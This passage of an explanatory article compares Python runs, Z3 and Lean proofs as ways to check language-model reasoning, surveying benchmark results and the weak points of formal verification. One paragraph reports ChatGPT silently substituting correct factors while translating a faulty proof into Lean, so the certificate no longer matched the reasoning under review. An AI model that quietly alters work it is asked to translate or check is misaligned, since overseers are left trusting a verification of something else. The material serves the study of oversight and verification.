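The additions never wrap around, so the program finds four classes instead of two, including {2, 4} and {3, 5}. It then takes one number from each class and tests whether every sum of two of these numbers is among them. This tests whether the classes are closed under addition, but the program never compares x + y with y + x. Since 3 + 3 is 6, which isn't among the numbers, the program prints "A / B is not abelian," which contradicts a true theorem.

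A correct test is short:

```python
def class_of(a):
    return frozenset((a + b) % 4 for b in B)

for x in A:
    for y in A:
        assert class_of((x + y) % 4) == class_of((y + x) % 4)
```

This goes through all 16 pairs without an error, which proves that this one quotient is abelian. But there are infinitely many abelian groups, and many of them have infinitely many elements. A proof covers them all at once. Write [x] for the class that contains x:

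```text
∀x ∀y  x + y = y + x
∀x ∀y  [x] + [y] = [x + y]
Therefore: ∀x ∀y  [x] + [y] = [y] + [x]
```

The first premise is that the group is abelian, and the second defines how to add classes. The proof is one line: [x] + [y] = [x + y] = [y + x] = [y] + [x]. It uses nothing about clocks or the number four, so it holds for any abelian group.

Another ICRAG program has the same limitation. The problem is to prove that a polynomial of degree *m* has *m* distinct roots if and only if it shares no root with its derivative. The program checks x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, whose roots are 1, 2 and 3, and reports that it passes. ICRAG's high score on these problems does not rule out such failures, because a language model rather than a proof checker graded the answers.

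### When checking every case is a proof

A run proves a general claim if the claim covers finitely many cases and the program tests every one of them correctly. The library program proves its conclusion about "all students" because the list contains every member. A loop over the 9,000 four-digit numbers proves that 9821 is the only solution to the digit puzzle.

Sometimes a short argument reduces infinitely many cases to a few. For example, the square of a whole number always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4. The remainder of the square depends only on the remainder of the number, so it is enough to square 0, 1, 2 and 3. Python can check those four cases, but the reduction needs a proof.

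Ordinary software has far too many possible inputs to test them all. There are 2²⁵⁶ different files of just 32 bytes. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into the Lean language. The converted code passed its tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

However, a single run can refute a general claim. One abelian group with a non-abelian quotient would have disproved the theorem, and Python is well suited to searching for such counterexamples.

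### What each side has to trust

Both kinds of result depend on software and on text that someone wrote:

| | Python run | Proof in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Software that produces the verdict | interpreter | proof checker |
| What the verdict rests on | libraries, helper code, helper answers and input values | axioms |
| Text that must match the original claim | the whole program | the formal statement and its definitions |

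On the Python side, model-answered calls and helper code written for a single question are much more likely to be wrong than the interpreter.

Lean limits how much software has to be trusted. As Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an unreliable AI found it. The kernel can still have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to a missing check in the kernel that allowed a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. A second, independently written checker also accepted the proof because an older version of it had an unrelated bug that let the proof through. The developers fixed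 the kernel within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

Lean now comes with a kernel that has a proof of consistency. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof rules out programming mistakes in that kernel but still assumes that set theory is consistent and that the compiler works. A translation of the kernel into another programming language guards against compiler bugs, since the two compilers are unlikely to have the same bug.

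Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, which makes them easy to inspect. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 uses only Lean's three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice. A Python program has no comparable list of its assumptions, so the invented 12-month limit in ICRAG's human rights example looked like any other line of code.

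The formal statement could still be wrong, because no kernel can check that it expresses the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as well-formed. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it.

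A misstatement that makes a claim too easy to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misworded the Goldbach conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so that 6 − 20 is 0, the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the misworded statement for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six kernel checks. Ordinary calculation exposed the fault, because 3 + 3 was the right sum for only one of the 999,998 even numbers tested.

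### What Python does better

Python handles arithmetic, dates and text with built-in features or its standard library. `date(2026, 12, 5).strftime("%A")` returns "Saturday", whereas in bare first-order logic someone would first have to write axioms for the lengths of the months and for leap years. Python can also reverse a word, search a long list or fetch a record from a database in a line or two. A prover can't look up who directed *Interstellar*, so someone has to supply the answer as a premise, and the proof establishes its conclusion only if that premise is true.

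Some of these advantages come with running code in any language. Z3 handles arithmetic and arrays, and Lean is a full programming language with a library for dates. Running a Lean program without proving anything about it establishes no more than running a Python program does.

Far more people can read Python than Lean, and anyone who can read a program can change an input and see what happens. This matters because formal specifications are hard to judge. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether rules in a formal logic of time would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a simple capture-the-flag game. They were right 45 percent of the time on average and tended to approve bad rules. Participants who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. However, the experiment did not compare the rules with Python programs, and people can also wrongly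 approve a program that looks familiar.

### Leaving the question to people

A solver can prove that two formulas mean the same, but it can't compare a formula with what someone had in mind. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* that only the user knows the intended meaning, so there is no second formula to compare with. In their main example, a function should return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. The model's most common formal version allowed −1 for any list, so a faulty function that returns −1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 satisfies it, although the right answer is 1 (counting from 0).

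Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, a Stanford blog post, argues that this is the right task to leave to people. AI systems produce arguments faster than anyone can read them, so people can't read them all carefully. But a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof. If the kernel checks the proof, a person only has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and decide whether they express the intended question. Miranda concedes that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, and that the person must really understand the formal text.

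The Riemann hypothesis is the best case for this argument. Its proof has 17 million lines, which nobody could check by reading. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, reports that two independent tools confirmed that the proof proves exactly that statement, and that several kernels accepted the proof. The community certified the result within a day.

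A Python program saves readers less checking than a formal proof does. The program specifies both what to compute and how, so a reader who wants to confirm that it answers the right question has to understand nearly all of it.

Statements in Lean aren't always short either. Xena points to a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the post's author knew of nobody who had checked the most intricate of them. The success of the proof is the strongest evidence that the statement is correct, since a badly wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

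Reviewing a specification and attempting a proof can each expose errors that the other misses. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a reviewer compared 300 formal specifications with their English descriptions. The review and the proof attempts together exposed 14 errors. In nine cases, the team had already completed a proof about the wrong specification, and only the reviewer noticed. In two others, the reviewer missed the error and a proof attempt exposed it.

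Software can also make the reviewer's job easier. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) has a model translate the formal text back into English without seeing the original, so that it can't repeat what the author meant. Two English versions are easier to compare than an English one and a formal one. Dai and colleagues have a model formalise the same request in two differently structured languages and accept the result only if a solver proves the versions equivalent. Both methods catch some mismatches, but they can miss a misreading.

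Another objection is that a person who checks only the statement learns that it is true but not why. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that trusting a Lean certificate is basically an appeal to authority. On this view, a proof is a dialogue in which a sceptic gains understanding by resisting someone's claim. An overseer can do without much of that understanding if they only have to accept or reject a result, but they probably need it to notice that the question was badly chosen.

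A certificate may also verify a different argument from the one under review. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression wrongly, as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. This confirms the theorem but not the original reasoning, which is a serious limitation for anyone checking a chain of thought.

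Miranda's argument also assumes there is a long proof to hand over. Miranda expects that most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. But for the claims people usually argue about, the formal part is short, and the dispute is entirely about which definitions and premises to choose. For example, the proof of "I have seven fruits" is a single addition that a kernel can check, but a person first has to decide whether the pepper counts as a fruit.

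## Python, solvers and theorem provers compared in experiments

A proof covers more situations than a run of a Python program, but to get one, a language model has to write formulas that a solver accepts and that mean the same as the original text. Experiments since 2023 have measured how often models do this, and whether they answer more questions correctly with a solver than with Python or plain prose.

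### Constraints instead of steps

In *SATLM* (2023), Ye, Chen and colleagues divide problem solving into parsing the text into a formal description, planning the steps that lead to the answer, and executing those steps. In a chain of thought, the model does all three. In PAL, the model parses and plans, and the Python interpreter executes the steps. In SATLM, the model only parses the problem into constraints, and the Z3 solver then finds values that satisfy them.

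One of their examples shows how planning can go wrong. Alex, Stan and Adelwolfe have caught 339 Pokémon together. Alex has caught 5 more than Stan, and Stan has caught 13 fewer than 4 times as many as Adelwolfe. How many has Stan caught? An ordinary Python program calculates one number after another, but the problem gives nobody's number to start from, so the model has to rearrange the equations itself. It did this wrongly, and its program printed −94. Its chain of thought confused two of the unknowns and arrived at 66. Written as constraints for Z3, the problem needs no rearranging:

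```python
from z3 import Ints, solve

stan, alex, adelwolfe = Ints("stan alex adelwolfe")
solve(
    alex == stan + 5,
    stan == 4 * adelwolfe - 13,
    stan + alex + adelwolfe == 339,
)
```

Z3 finds that Stan has caught 147, Alex 152 and Adelwolfe 40. Each line corresponds to one statement in the problem, so the translation is also easier to check than a rearranged formula.

Ye and colleagues tested the method with Codex. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

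| Task | Chain of thought | Python program | SATLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 62.7 | 72.7 | 71.8 |
| School maths with systems of equations | 46.5 | 43.4 | 69.4 |
| Algebra problems | 53.6 | 52.3 | 77.5 |
| Law school admission test | 23.5 | not tested | 35.0 |

The solver made no real difference on ordinary school maths, where the text usually gives the steps in a workable order. It helped a lot on problems where several equations had to hold at once. The law school questions have five options each, so even 35.0 percent is not far above the 20 percent expected from guessing.

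Unlike a Python interpreter, Z3 can also detect that the constraints contradict each other or that more than one answer satisfies them. Either result suggests a faulty translation, so the system can decline to answer.

Two other systems from 2023 are still reference points. Logic-LM uses a different formal language and solver for each type of problem, and falls back on chain-of-thought reasoning if the formulas don't run. LINC translates every problem into first-order logic for the theorem prover Prover9 and takes a majority vote over several translations.

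### Four formats on 66 tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models answer the same questions in prose, in Python, in Z3 and with python-constraint. The last is a Python library for constraint satisfaction problems. It searches the possible values of each variable for a combination that breaks no rule. The 66 tasks covered deduction (from rules to a conclusion), induction (from examples to a rule), abduction (from an observation to an explanation) and mixtures of the three. Models had up to three rounds to revise code that failed.

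All figures are percentages. The last column is the accuracy divided by the share of programs that ran, assuming that failed programs counted as wrong answers.

| Model | Format | Accuracy | Programs that ran | Accuracy when the program ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | prose | 66.7 | | |
| GPT-4o | Python | 64.0 | 91.5 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | Z3 | 54.5 | 87.4 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | python-constraint | 53.0 | 84.0 | 63 |
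| Qwen2.5-72B | prose | 63.4 | | |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Python | 54.0 | 85.1 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Z3 | 42.5 | 79.6 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | python-constraint | 43.0 | 75.2 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | prose | 52.3 | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Python | 37.0 | 78.6 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Z3 | 33.0 | 70.0 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | python-constraint | 25.0 | 52.1 | 48 |

Prose did best overall for all three models, and Python did best among the formal languages. For the smallest model, Python led the other formal languages only because a larger share of its programs ran. Programs that ran were about equally accurate in all three languages. With the two larger models, Python programs were also more often right when they ran.

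The averages hide large differences between tasks. With GPT-4o, prose was best for recognising sarcasm, judging cartoon captions, and most induction and abduction tasks. Python was best for matching brackets and tracking objects that people swap. Z3 did well at spotting formal fallacies, and python-constraint was best on the law school questions, which mostly consist of constraints. Prose was also best for school maths, contrary to the results for PAL and SATLM. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so much written-out mathematics that code no longer helps them there.

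Formal languages trailed prose most on difficult tasks, and no format made the models good at induction. This is unsurprising, because a solver can apply a rule but the model still has to find it. One reasoning model, QwQ-32B, was highly accurate in all four formats. Current models are much stronger than any of these, so the gap between prose and formal languages has probably narrowed.

### Logic-grid puzzles

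A logic-grid puzzle might describe four houses in a row and ask who lives in each, what they drink and what they do for a living. The clues are statements like "the artist lives next to Arnold". These puzzles are hard to solve in prose because a wrong guess may not lead to a contradiction until many steps later. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) uses 1,000 such puzzles, 40 of each size. GPT-4o solved 28.2 percent by chain of thought, 58.8 percent by writing Prolog and 71.7 percent by writing Python.

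With *h* houses and *f* features, there are (*h*!)ᶠ possible arrangements, because each feature can be spread over the houses in *h*! ways. A selection of the sizes shows where Prolog fell behind (accuracy in percent):

| Houses | Features | Possible arrangements | Chain of thought | Python | Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 216 | 37.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.7 million | 0 | 70.0 | 75.0 |
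| 4 | 5 | 8 million | 0 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 191 million | 2.5 | 65.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 207 million | 2.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 139 quadrillion | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |

Prolog scored zero at all eight sizes with more than 190 million arrangements because its stack overflowed, meaning that it ran out of the memory it uses to track unfinished steps. At the other 17 sizes, Prolog averaged 86.5 percent and Python 88.1 percent, so the overflows account for nearly all of Python's lead.

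The overflows don't show that Prolog is unsuited to these puzzles, because the example program in the prompt filled in every name, lunch and colour before it tested the first clue, and GPT-4o copied this structure. A Prolog program that tested clues earlier would have had far fewer arrangements to try. The Python programs passed the clues to python-constraint instead of working through them in ordinary step-by-step code. The experiment therefore compares two ways of searching more than it compares Python with logic.

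The example, which showed each clue as a comment with the matching constraint underneath, mattered a great deal. Without it, GPT-4o tended to write step-by-step programs that skipped part of the reasoning, and it solved only 38.1 percent of the puzzles in Python and 28.9 percent in Prolog.

Programs written in Prolog were also invalid more often. On school maths problems with large numbers, GPT-4o without an example got 49 percent right on its first attempt in Prolog and 75 percent in Python. When it could retry after each syntax error, up to ten attempts in all, the scores were 71 and 76 percent. Even then, 80 of the 1,319 Prolog programs never ran.

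Formal translation did worst on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions that come with lists of everyday facts. GPT-4o answered 81.8 percent of the questions correctly with chain of thought and 27.4 percent with Prolog. One question asks which measurement is best expressed in light-years. The chain of thought used the fact that stars are light-years apart to answer "the distance between stars". The Prolog program translated each of the 25 facts reasonably but didn't connect the right ones. Its final rule selected anything that measures how far an object moves, which led to the wrong answer, "distance moved".

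### The same logic in different notations

*Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) compared four logic languages using seven models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. The problems came from ProntoQA and ProofWriter, two collections of artificial puzzles about facts and if-then rules. Pyke, a rule language for Python, averaged 45.8 percent. Answer set programming (ASP), a logic language that finds sets of facts consistent with given rules, averaged 53.9 percent. First-order logic averaged 60.4 percent in the notation of NLTK, a Python library, and 65.3 percent in the usual notation with symbols such as ∀.

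The last two languages express the same logic, and Prover9 does the reasoning for both, so any real difference between them must come from how well the models write each notation. The difference is small enough to be partly due to chance, but the models' errors make it plausible that notation matters. Models left out line breaks in Pyke, and in ASP they combined the two kinds of negation, `-` and `not`, into invalid expressions like `-not p1(wren)`.

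No language was best for every model. Llama-8B averaged 6.8 percent with ASP and 54.9 percent with NLTK, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did best with ASP, at 88.8 percent, when it had enough room to write out its reasoning. Beiser and colleagues suspect that the amount of each language in a model's training data explains much of this variation.

They also separate two ways of failing:

accuracy = share of translations that run × accuracy of those that run

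ASP translations ran fairly often but were less reliable when they did. NLTK translations that ran were right more than 60 percent of the time. A system can therefore improve by producing valid code more often or by translating the meaning correctly more often, and the first is much easier to measure.

### Valid code and what it proves

Language models are trained on far more Python than Z3 or Prolog, so more of their Python programs run without errors. But a successful run proves less in Python than in Z3, because Z3 can check every situation the premises allow.

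This stronger guarantee didn't make the answers more accurate in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. For every 100 questions that GPT-4o translated into Z3, about 87 programs ran and only about 55 gave the right answer. For the 32 or so that ran but didn't give the right answer, the solver's logic was almost certainly sound, so the fault must usually have been in what the model wrote. A solver removes errors of planning and execution, which helps most with puzzles and simultaneous equations. It helps little with tasks where the difficulty is understanding the text.

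Getting more code to run can also make the code that runs less accurate. In *FoVer* (2025), by Pei, Du and Jin, a model writes logical formulas for Z3. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written partly by experts, 77.8 percent of GPT-4o's translations ran, and 79.7 percent of those were right. The most common fault was a type mismatch, such as applying a function meant for people to a city. Pei and colleagues then told the model to treat everything as the same type. The share that ran rose to 96.1 percent, but accuracy among those fell to 73.3 percent. Overall accuracy still rose from 62.1 to 70.4 percent, slightly below the 72.4 percent for chain of thought.

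### Python as a way to write logic

Most of the better systems combine Python with a solver. The program about Pokémon is valid Python, but Python only assembles the three equations, and Z3 solves them. Ye and colleagues chose Python syntax because their models' training data contained so much of it.

In FoVer, the model writes a Python function that returns the premises and the conclusion as Z3 formulas, with definitions and unstated common knowledge listed separately. On ProofWriter, 97.0 percent of GPT-4o's functions ran, and 98.5 percent of those gave the right answer. *Logic-LM* used Pyke on the same questions, and only 50.5 percent of its translations ran. Pyke has no direct way to write "not", so the model often inserted a symbol that Pyke didn't accept.

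Liu (2025), in *Few-Shot Natural Language to First-Order Logic Translation via Code Generation*, uses Python only to build the formula. The model calls 15 prepared functions, one for each element of first-order logic. In this style, the rule that whoever is kind and quiet is nice would look like this:

```python
x = Variable("x")
kind = Predicate("Kind", [x])
quiet = Predicate("Quiet", [x])
nice = Predicate("Nice", [x])
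rule = Implication(Conjunction(kind, quiet), nice)
formula = UniversalQuantification(rule, x)
```

Running this code only produces the formula ∀x (Kind(x) ∧ Quiet(x) → Nice(x)), which a prover can then use to determine whether someone is nice. The model builds the formula in small pieces, so it doesn't have to balance a long row of brackets. With GPT-3.5, the method scored 7.8 and 9.6 points higher on two datasets than LogicLLaMA, a model trained specifically for this kind of translation. The score measures how closely a formula's truth table matches that of a reference formula, so a high score doesn't always mean an exact match.

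Combining Python with a solver also brings in Python's own pitfalls. Z3's Python interface uses `And(a, b)` for "and". If a model writes `stan == 147 and alex == 152` instead, Python evaluates the `and` by its own rule and passes only the first equation to Z3. Python gives no error message, and Z3 correctly solves a problem that lacks the second constraint.

### Checking ordinary reasoning with a solver

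A model can also reason in prose and leave the formal language to a checker, as in VeryTrace. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translates each step of a finished chain of thought into first-order logic and tests it with Z3. If a step doesn't follow from what came before, a model looks for a missing premise in the question, a source document or common sense. The step passes if it follows once the new premise is added.

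In their example, a child qualifies for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. The chain states that Charlie is at most 18 that year. The year of birth alone doesn't entail this, so VeriCoT supplies a premise about ages:

```text
birthYear(charlie) = 2005
∀x ∀y  age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)
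Therefore: age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18
```

The added premise helps a reader by making the hidden assumption explicit. VeriCoT labels failed steps as contradictory, ungrounded (no suitable premise could be found) or untranslatable. Feng and colleagues write that the step "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict the premise about ages. But both could be true, for instance if Charlie were 14, so by their own definitions the step would be ungrounded.

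They tested VeriCoT on chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their word for the third column is precision, and the fourth column follows from their figures. All numbers are percentages:

| Questions | Chains that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among the rest | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 60.8 | 75.8 |
| Tax law | 15.2 | 87.0 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
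| Biomedicine | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80.5 | 81.4 |

On the artificial puzzles in ProofWriter, a pass was strong evidence of a right answer. On the biomedical questions, a chain that passed was only 4 percentage points more likely to have the right answer than one that failed. The table measures only answers, so the reasoning behind them may still differ in quality. Most failures were ungrounded steps. The premises are also a weak point because a model supplies them. A second model judged 16 percent of the common-sense premises about tax law unacceptable.

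Pei and colleagues tested FoVer on a similar task, using chains of thought that people had labelled as logically correct or incorrect. On questions that combine several facts, GPT-4o judged 55.0 percent of the chains correctly by itself and 74.2 percent with FoVer. On StrategyQA, which includes questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, GPT-4o did better by itself, with 79.2 percent against 59.2 percent with FoVer. Only 71.7 percent of FoVer's functions ran on this set, although 82.6 percent of those gave the right verdict. The questions often had vague wording, such as whether something is "longer than every number discovered in Pi".

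Letting the model add common knowledge raised FoVer's accuracy on StrategyQA from 50.8 to 59.2 percent, because real arguments leave a lot unsaid. It hurt results on ProofWriter, where the rules often contradict everyday facts, so common knowledge clashed with the premises and fewer functions produced a verdict.

### Testing the translation itself

A solver's verdict is only as good as the formulas, and Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025), in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, test them with concrete examples. They call the method semantic self-verification. One law school puzzle is about technicians who repair radios, televisions and video recorders. A condition in it is that Stacy doesn't repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A model could translate this in two ways:

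```text
Wrong:  ∃m ¬(Repairs(stacy, m) ∧ Repairs(yolanda, m))
Right:  ∀m ¬(Repairs(stacy, m) ∧ Repairs(yolanda, m))
```

The symbol ∃m means "for some m". The wrong version is satisfied if Stacy and Yolanda don't both repair at least one type of machine. The model separately writes one example that the condition allows (Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions) and one that it forbids (both repair televisions). Z3 then tests the formula against each example. The wrong formula allows both women to repair televisions, so it fails the second test, and the model tries to correct it.

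With GPT-4, the method answered 71.3 percent of the law school questions correctly, compared with 43.0 percent for *Logic-LM*. In 21.7 percent of cases, every constraint passed its tests, and all of those answers were right once the researchers had corrected errors in the answer key. On four easier datasets, between 25.0 and 75.2 percent of cases passed, again with no wrong answers. However, the law school result rests on only 50 verified answers, and a method with a true precision of 93 percent could also produce it.

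The weaker GPT-3.5 made translation errors that the tests did not catch. It merged "Gary is nice" and "Gary is kind" into one property, and neither example distinguished the two. In another case, it translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the formula and the test. It also added the statement in question to the premises, an error that no test of the individual constraints could catch.

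These failures are possible because the same model writes both the formula and the tests. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) avoids this by checking the formula against a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. Software uses the grammar to work out the possible readings of a sentence and converts them into first-order logic. Z3 then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a book, not necessarily the same one, and FOL-Proof accepts a formula for either reading.

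Clark and Katz used it as a filter on translations by three small models. A reasoning program answered a question only if every premise and the question itself had passed. All of its answers were right, but one doubtful premise was enough to block a question:

| Dataset | Questions answered with FOL-Proof | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy of answers without the filter, best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
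| ProofWriter | 25.5% | 100% | 87.2% |
| RuleTaker | 70.2% | 100% | 88.9% |
| PrOntoQA | 56.7% | 100% | 98.8% |

Language models were much worse at judging translations. In a test with long sentences, half of the formulas contained one deliberate error, such as a missing negation. The best model judge accepted 98.8 percent of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9 percent of the faulty ones. FOL-Proof classified all 2,000 formulas correctly.

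The method needs a separate profile of rules for each subject area to turn the grammar's analysis into logic, and the datasets used here have simple, regular sentences. FOL-Proof doesn't recognise synonyms, and it accepts readings that are grammatically possible but that hardly anyone would intend. In five cases it accepted a formula for "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P".

### Training on solver verdicts

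A solver's verdicts can also serve as feedback. Feng and colleagues showed Claude the steps that had failed and asked it to revise its reasoning. On ProofWriter, the share of chains that passed rose from 45.2 to 60.1 percent, but overall accuracy fell slightly, from 75.8 to 74.1 percent. The precision of a pass also fell, from 94.1 to 90.1 percent, so a pass became weaker evidence.

Training gave somewhat better results. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 1,200 of Claude's chains. The model answered 51.1 percent of the ProofWriter questions correctly when all the chains had passed VeriCoT, and 47.3 percent when the chains were selected at random. On biomedical questions, the scores were 79.7 and 78.5 percent. Further training on about 900 pairs of passing and failing chains raised the pass rate by 4 to 5 points on both sets but barely changed accuracy.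 In a separate reinforcement-learning experiment, adding VeriCoT's result to a reward for right answers raised accuracy by 1.0 and 1.4 points.

Jiang and colleagues used a simpler filter. They had GPT-4o answer training questions several times in each of the four formats and kept only the attempts that ran and gave the right answer. Adding these to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its accuracy with python-constraint from 20.0 to 37.0 percent, with Z3 from 27.1 to 34.8 percent, and with Python from 40.0 to 44.0 percent. In Python, the gain came entirely from more programs running, since the accuracy of those that ran stayed at about 53 percent. With python-constraint, the accuracy of programs that ran rose from about 38 to 54 percent, so the model also learned to state constraints more accurately.

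Training the model only on Python examples also improved its results in prose, Z3 and python-constraint, but training it only on python-constraint examples lowered its accuracy in Python by 15.8 points.

### Costs, coverage and guarantees

The methods that check most thoroughly also leave the most questions unverified, so they suit cases where a person can handle those questions. The coverage figures for plain Python and Z3 are for GPT-4o on Jiang and colleagues' 66 tasks. The other figures come from different models and datasets, so small differences between rows mean little.

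| Method | Extra work | Coverage | What a positive result guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python program | One program, with corrections if it fails | 91.5% of programs ran | The output follows from the program |
| Z3 constraints | One set of constraints, with corrections if it fails | 87.4% of programs ran | The answer fits the constraints as written |
| FoVer | A long prompt and one Python function | 72 to 97% of functions ran | The verdict follows from the formulas, including any common knowledge the model added |
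| VeriCoT | Several model calls for each step | 15 to 45% of chains passed | Each translated step follows from the listed premises |
| Semantic self-verification | Two examples per constraint, and repeated attempts if a test fails | 22 to 75% of answers verified | Each constraint agrees with its examples |
| FOL-Proof | Grammatical analysis of every sentence, and a rule profile for each subject area | 26 to 70% of questions answered | Each formula matches a reading that the grammar allows |

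## Where the method fails on tasks about words

An interpreter or solver treats a word like `fruit` as a label. This is fine when an answer depends on a word's letters or on word order, because a program can inspect those directly. When the answer depends on what a word means, the program has to get the meaning from elsewhere, usually a language model, so running the program adds little to the model's own judgement.

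### Letters and order

Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, so they can make spelling mistakes that few people would make. *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting the r's in "strawberry", which GPT-4o got wrong in prose and right with code. In Python, `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3. On a set of questions about letters, GPT-4o scored 71 percent when prompted to answer in text and 100 percent when prompted to write code.

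Sorting words alphabetically is just as easy to program. In Li and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 sorted 50 percent of the lists correctly with a chain of thought and 99 percent with Chain of Code. The improvement came from the interpreter, since the model got only 54 percent right when it simulated the program itself.

Even sorting words alphabetically requires someone to choose a rule. Python's `sorted` puts "Zebra" before "apple", because it places capital letters before lower-case ones. It also puts "élan" after "zebra". But once a programmer has chosen an ordering, ordinary code can apply it to any list without calling a model.

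### Seven fruits or eight

The total in the fruit program is seven or eight, depending on whether `is_fruit` accepts the pepper. Li and colleagues give seven, as a cook would, but a botanist would count eight because a pepper grows from a flower and contains seeds.

Running the program again can't settle the disagreement between the cook and the botanist, because they agree about everything in the bag and differ only in how they use the word "fruit".

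A program can at least show how much depends on the word:

```python
for pepper_counts in (False, True):
    total = 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 + pepper_counts
    print(pepper_counts, total == 7)
```

Python treats True as 1 in a sum, so the claim comes out true if the pepper doesn't count as a fruit and false if it does. A reader can then ask the speaker which sense of "fruit" they meant. The programmer could also specify a sense in the call, as in `is_fruit(word, sense="culinary")`. This gives the model a clearer question and makes the choice visible to readers, but it doesn't show that the speaker meant the culinary sense.

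### Results task by task

BIG-Bench Hard has several tasks about words. Li and colleagues tested them with text-davinci-003, a model from 2022, and Chen and Tanaka-Ishii ran Chain of Code again in 2025 with GPT-4o-mini. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Task | 2022 model: direct answer | Chain of thought | Chain of Code | GPT-4o-mini: direct answer | Chain of thought | Chain of Code |
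|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 51 | 50 | 99 | 49 | 51 | 88 |
| Closing brackets | 6 | 50 | 100 | 38 | 50 | 72 |
| Adjective order | 63 | 64 | 98 | 81 | 85 | 91 |
| Sarcasm | 70 | 71 | 76 | 74 | 76 | 86 |
| What a pronoun refers to | 70 | 68 | 71 | 49 | 44 | 50 |
| Type of translation error | 66 | 61 | 58 | 55 | 58 | 55 |
| Humorous name edits | 76 | 70 | 55 | 85 | 84 | 81 |

With the 2022 model, Python alone scored 100 percent on sorting and 99 percent on brackets. It scored zero on the other five tasks, which need the model to answer calls.

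In the name-editing task, Ruin Names, the model picks which small change to the name of a film, band or artist is funny, such as changing *Jaws* to *Paws*. Chain of Code scored 21 points lower on this task than direct answering with the 2022 model, and 4 points lower with GPT-4o-mini. On translation errors, it scored 8 points lower with the 2022 model and tied with GPT-4o-mini.

The results for sarcasm are mixed. Chain of Code had a small lead with the 2022 model and a larger one with GPT-4o-mini, but Jiang and colleagues found that prose worked best with GPT-4o. BIG-Bench Hard has roughly 250 questions per task, so a gap of a few points can be due to chance.

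Chain of Code ties with chain of thought on the language tasks because of Hyperbaton, a task about adjective order. Without that task, Chain of Code would average 71.4 percent with the 2022 model, and chain of thought would average 74.5 percent.

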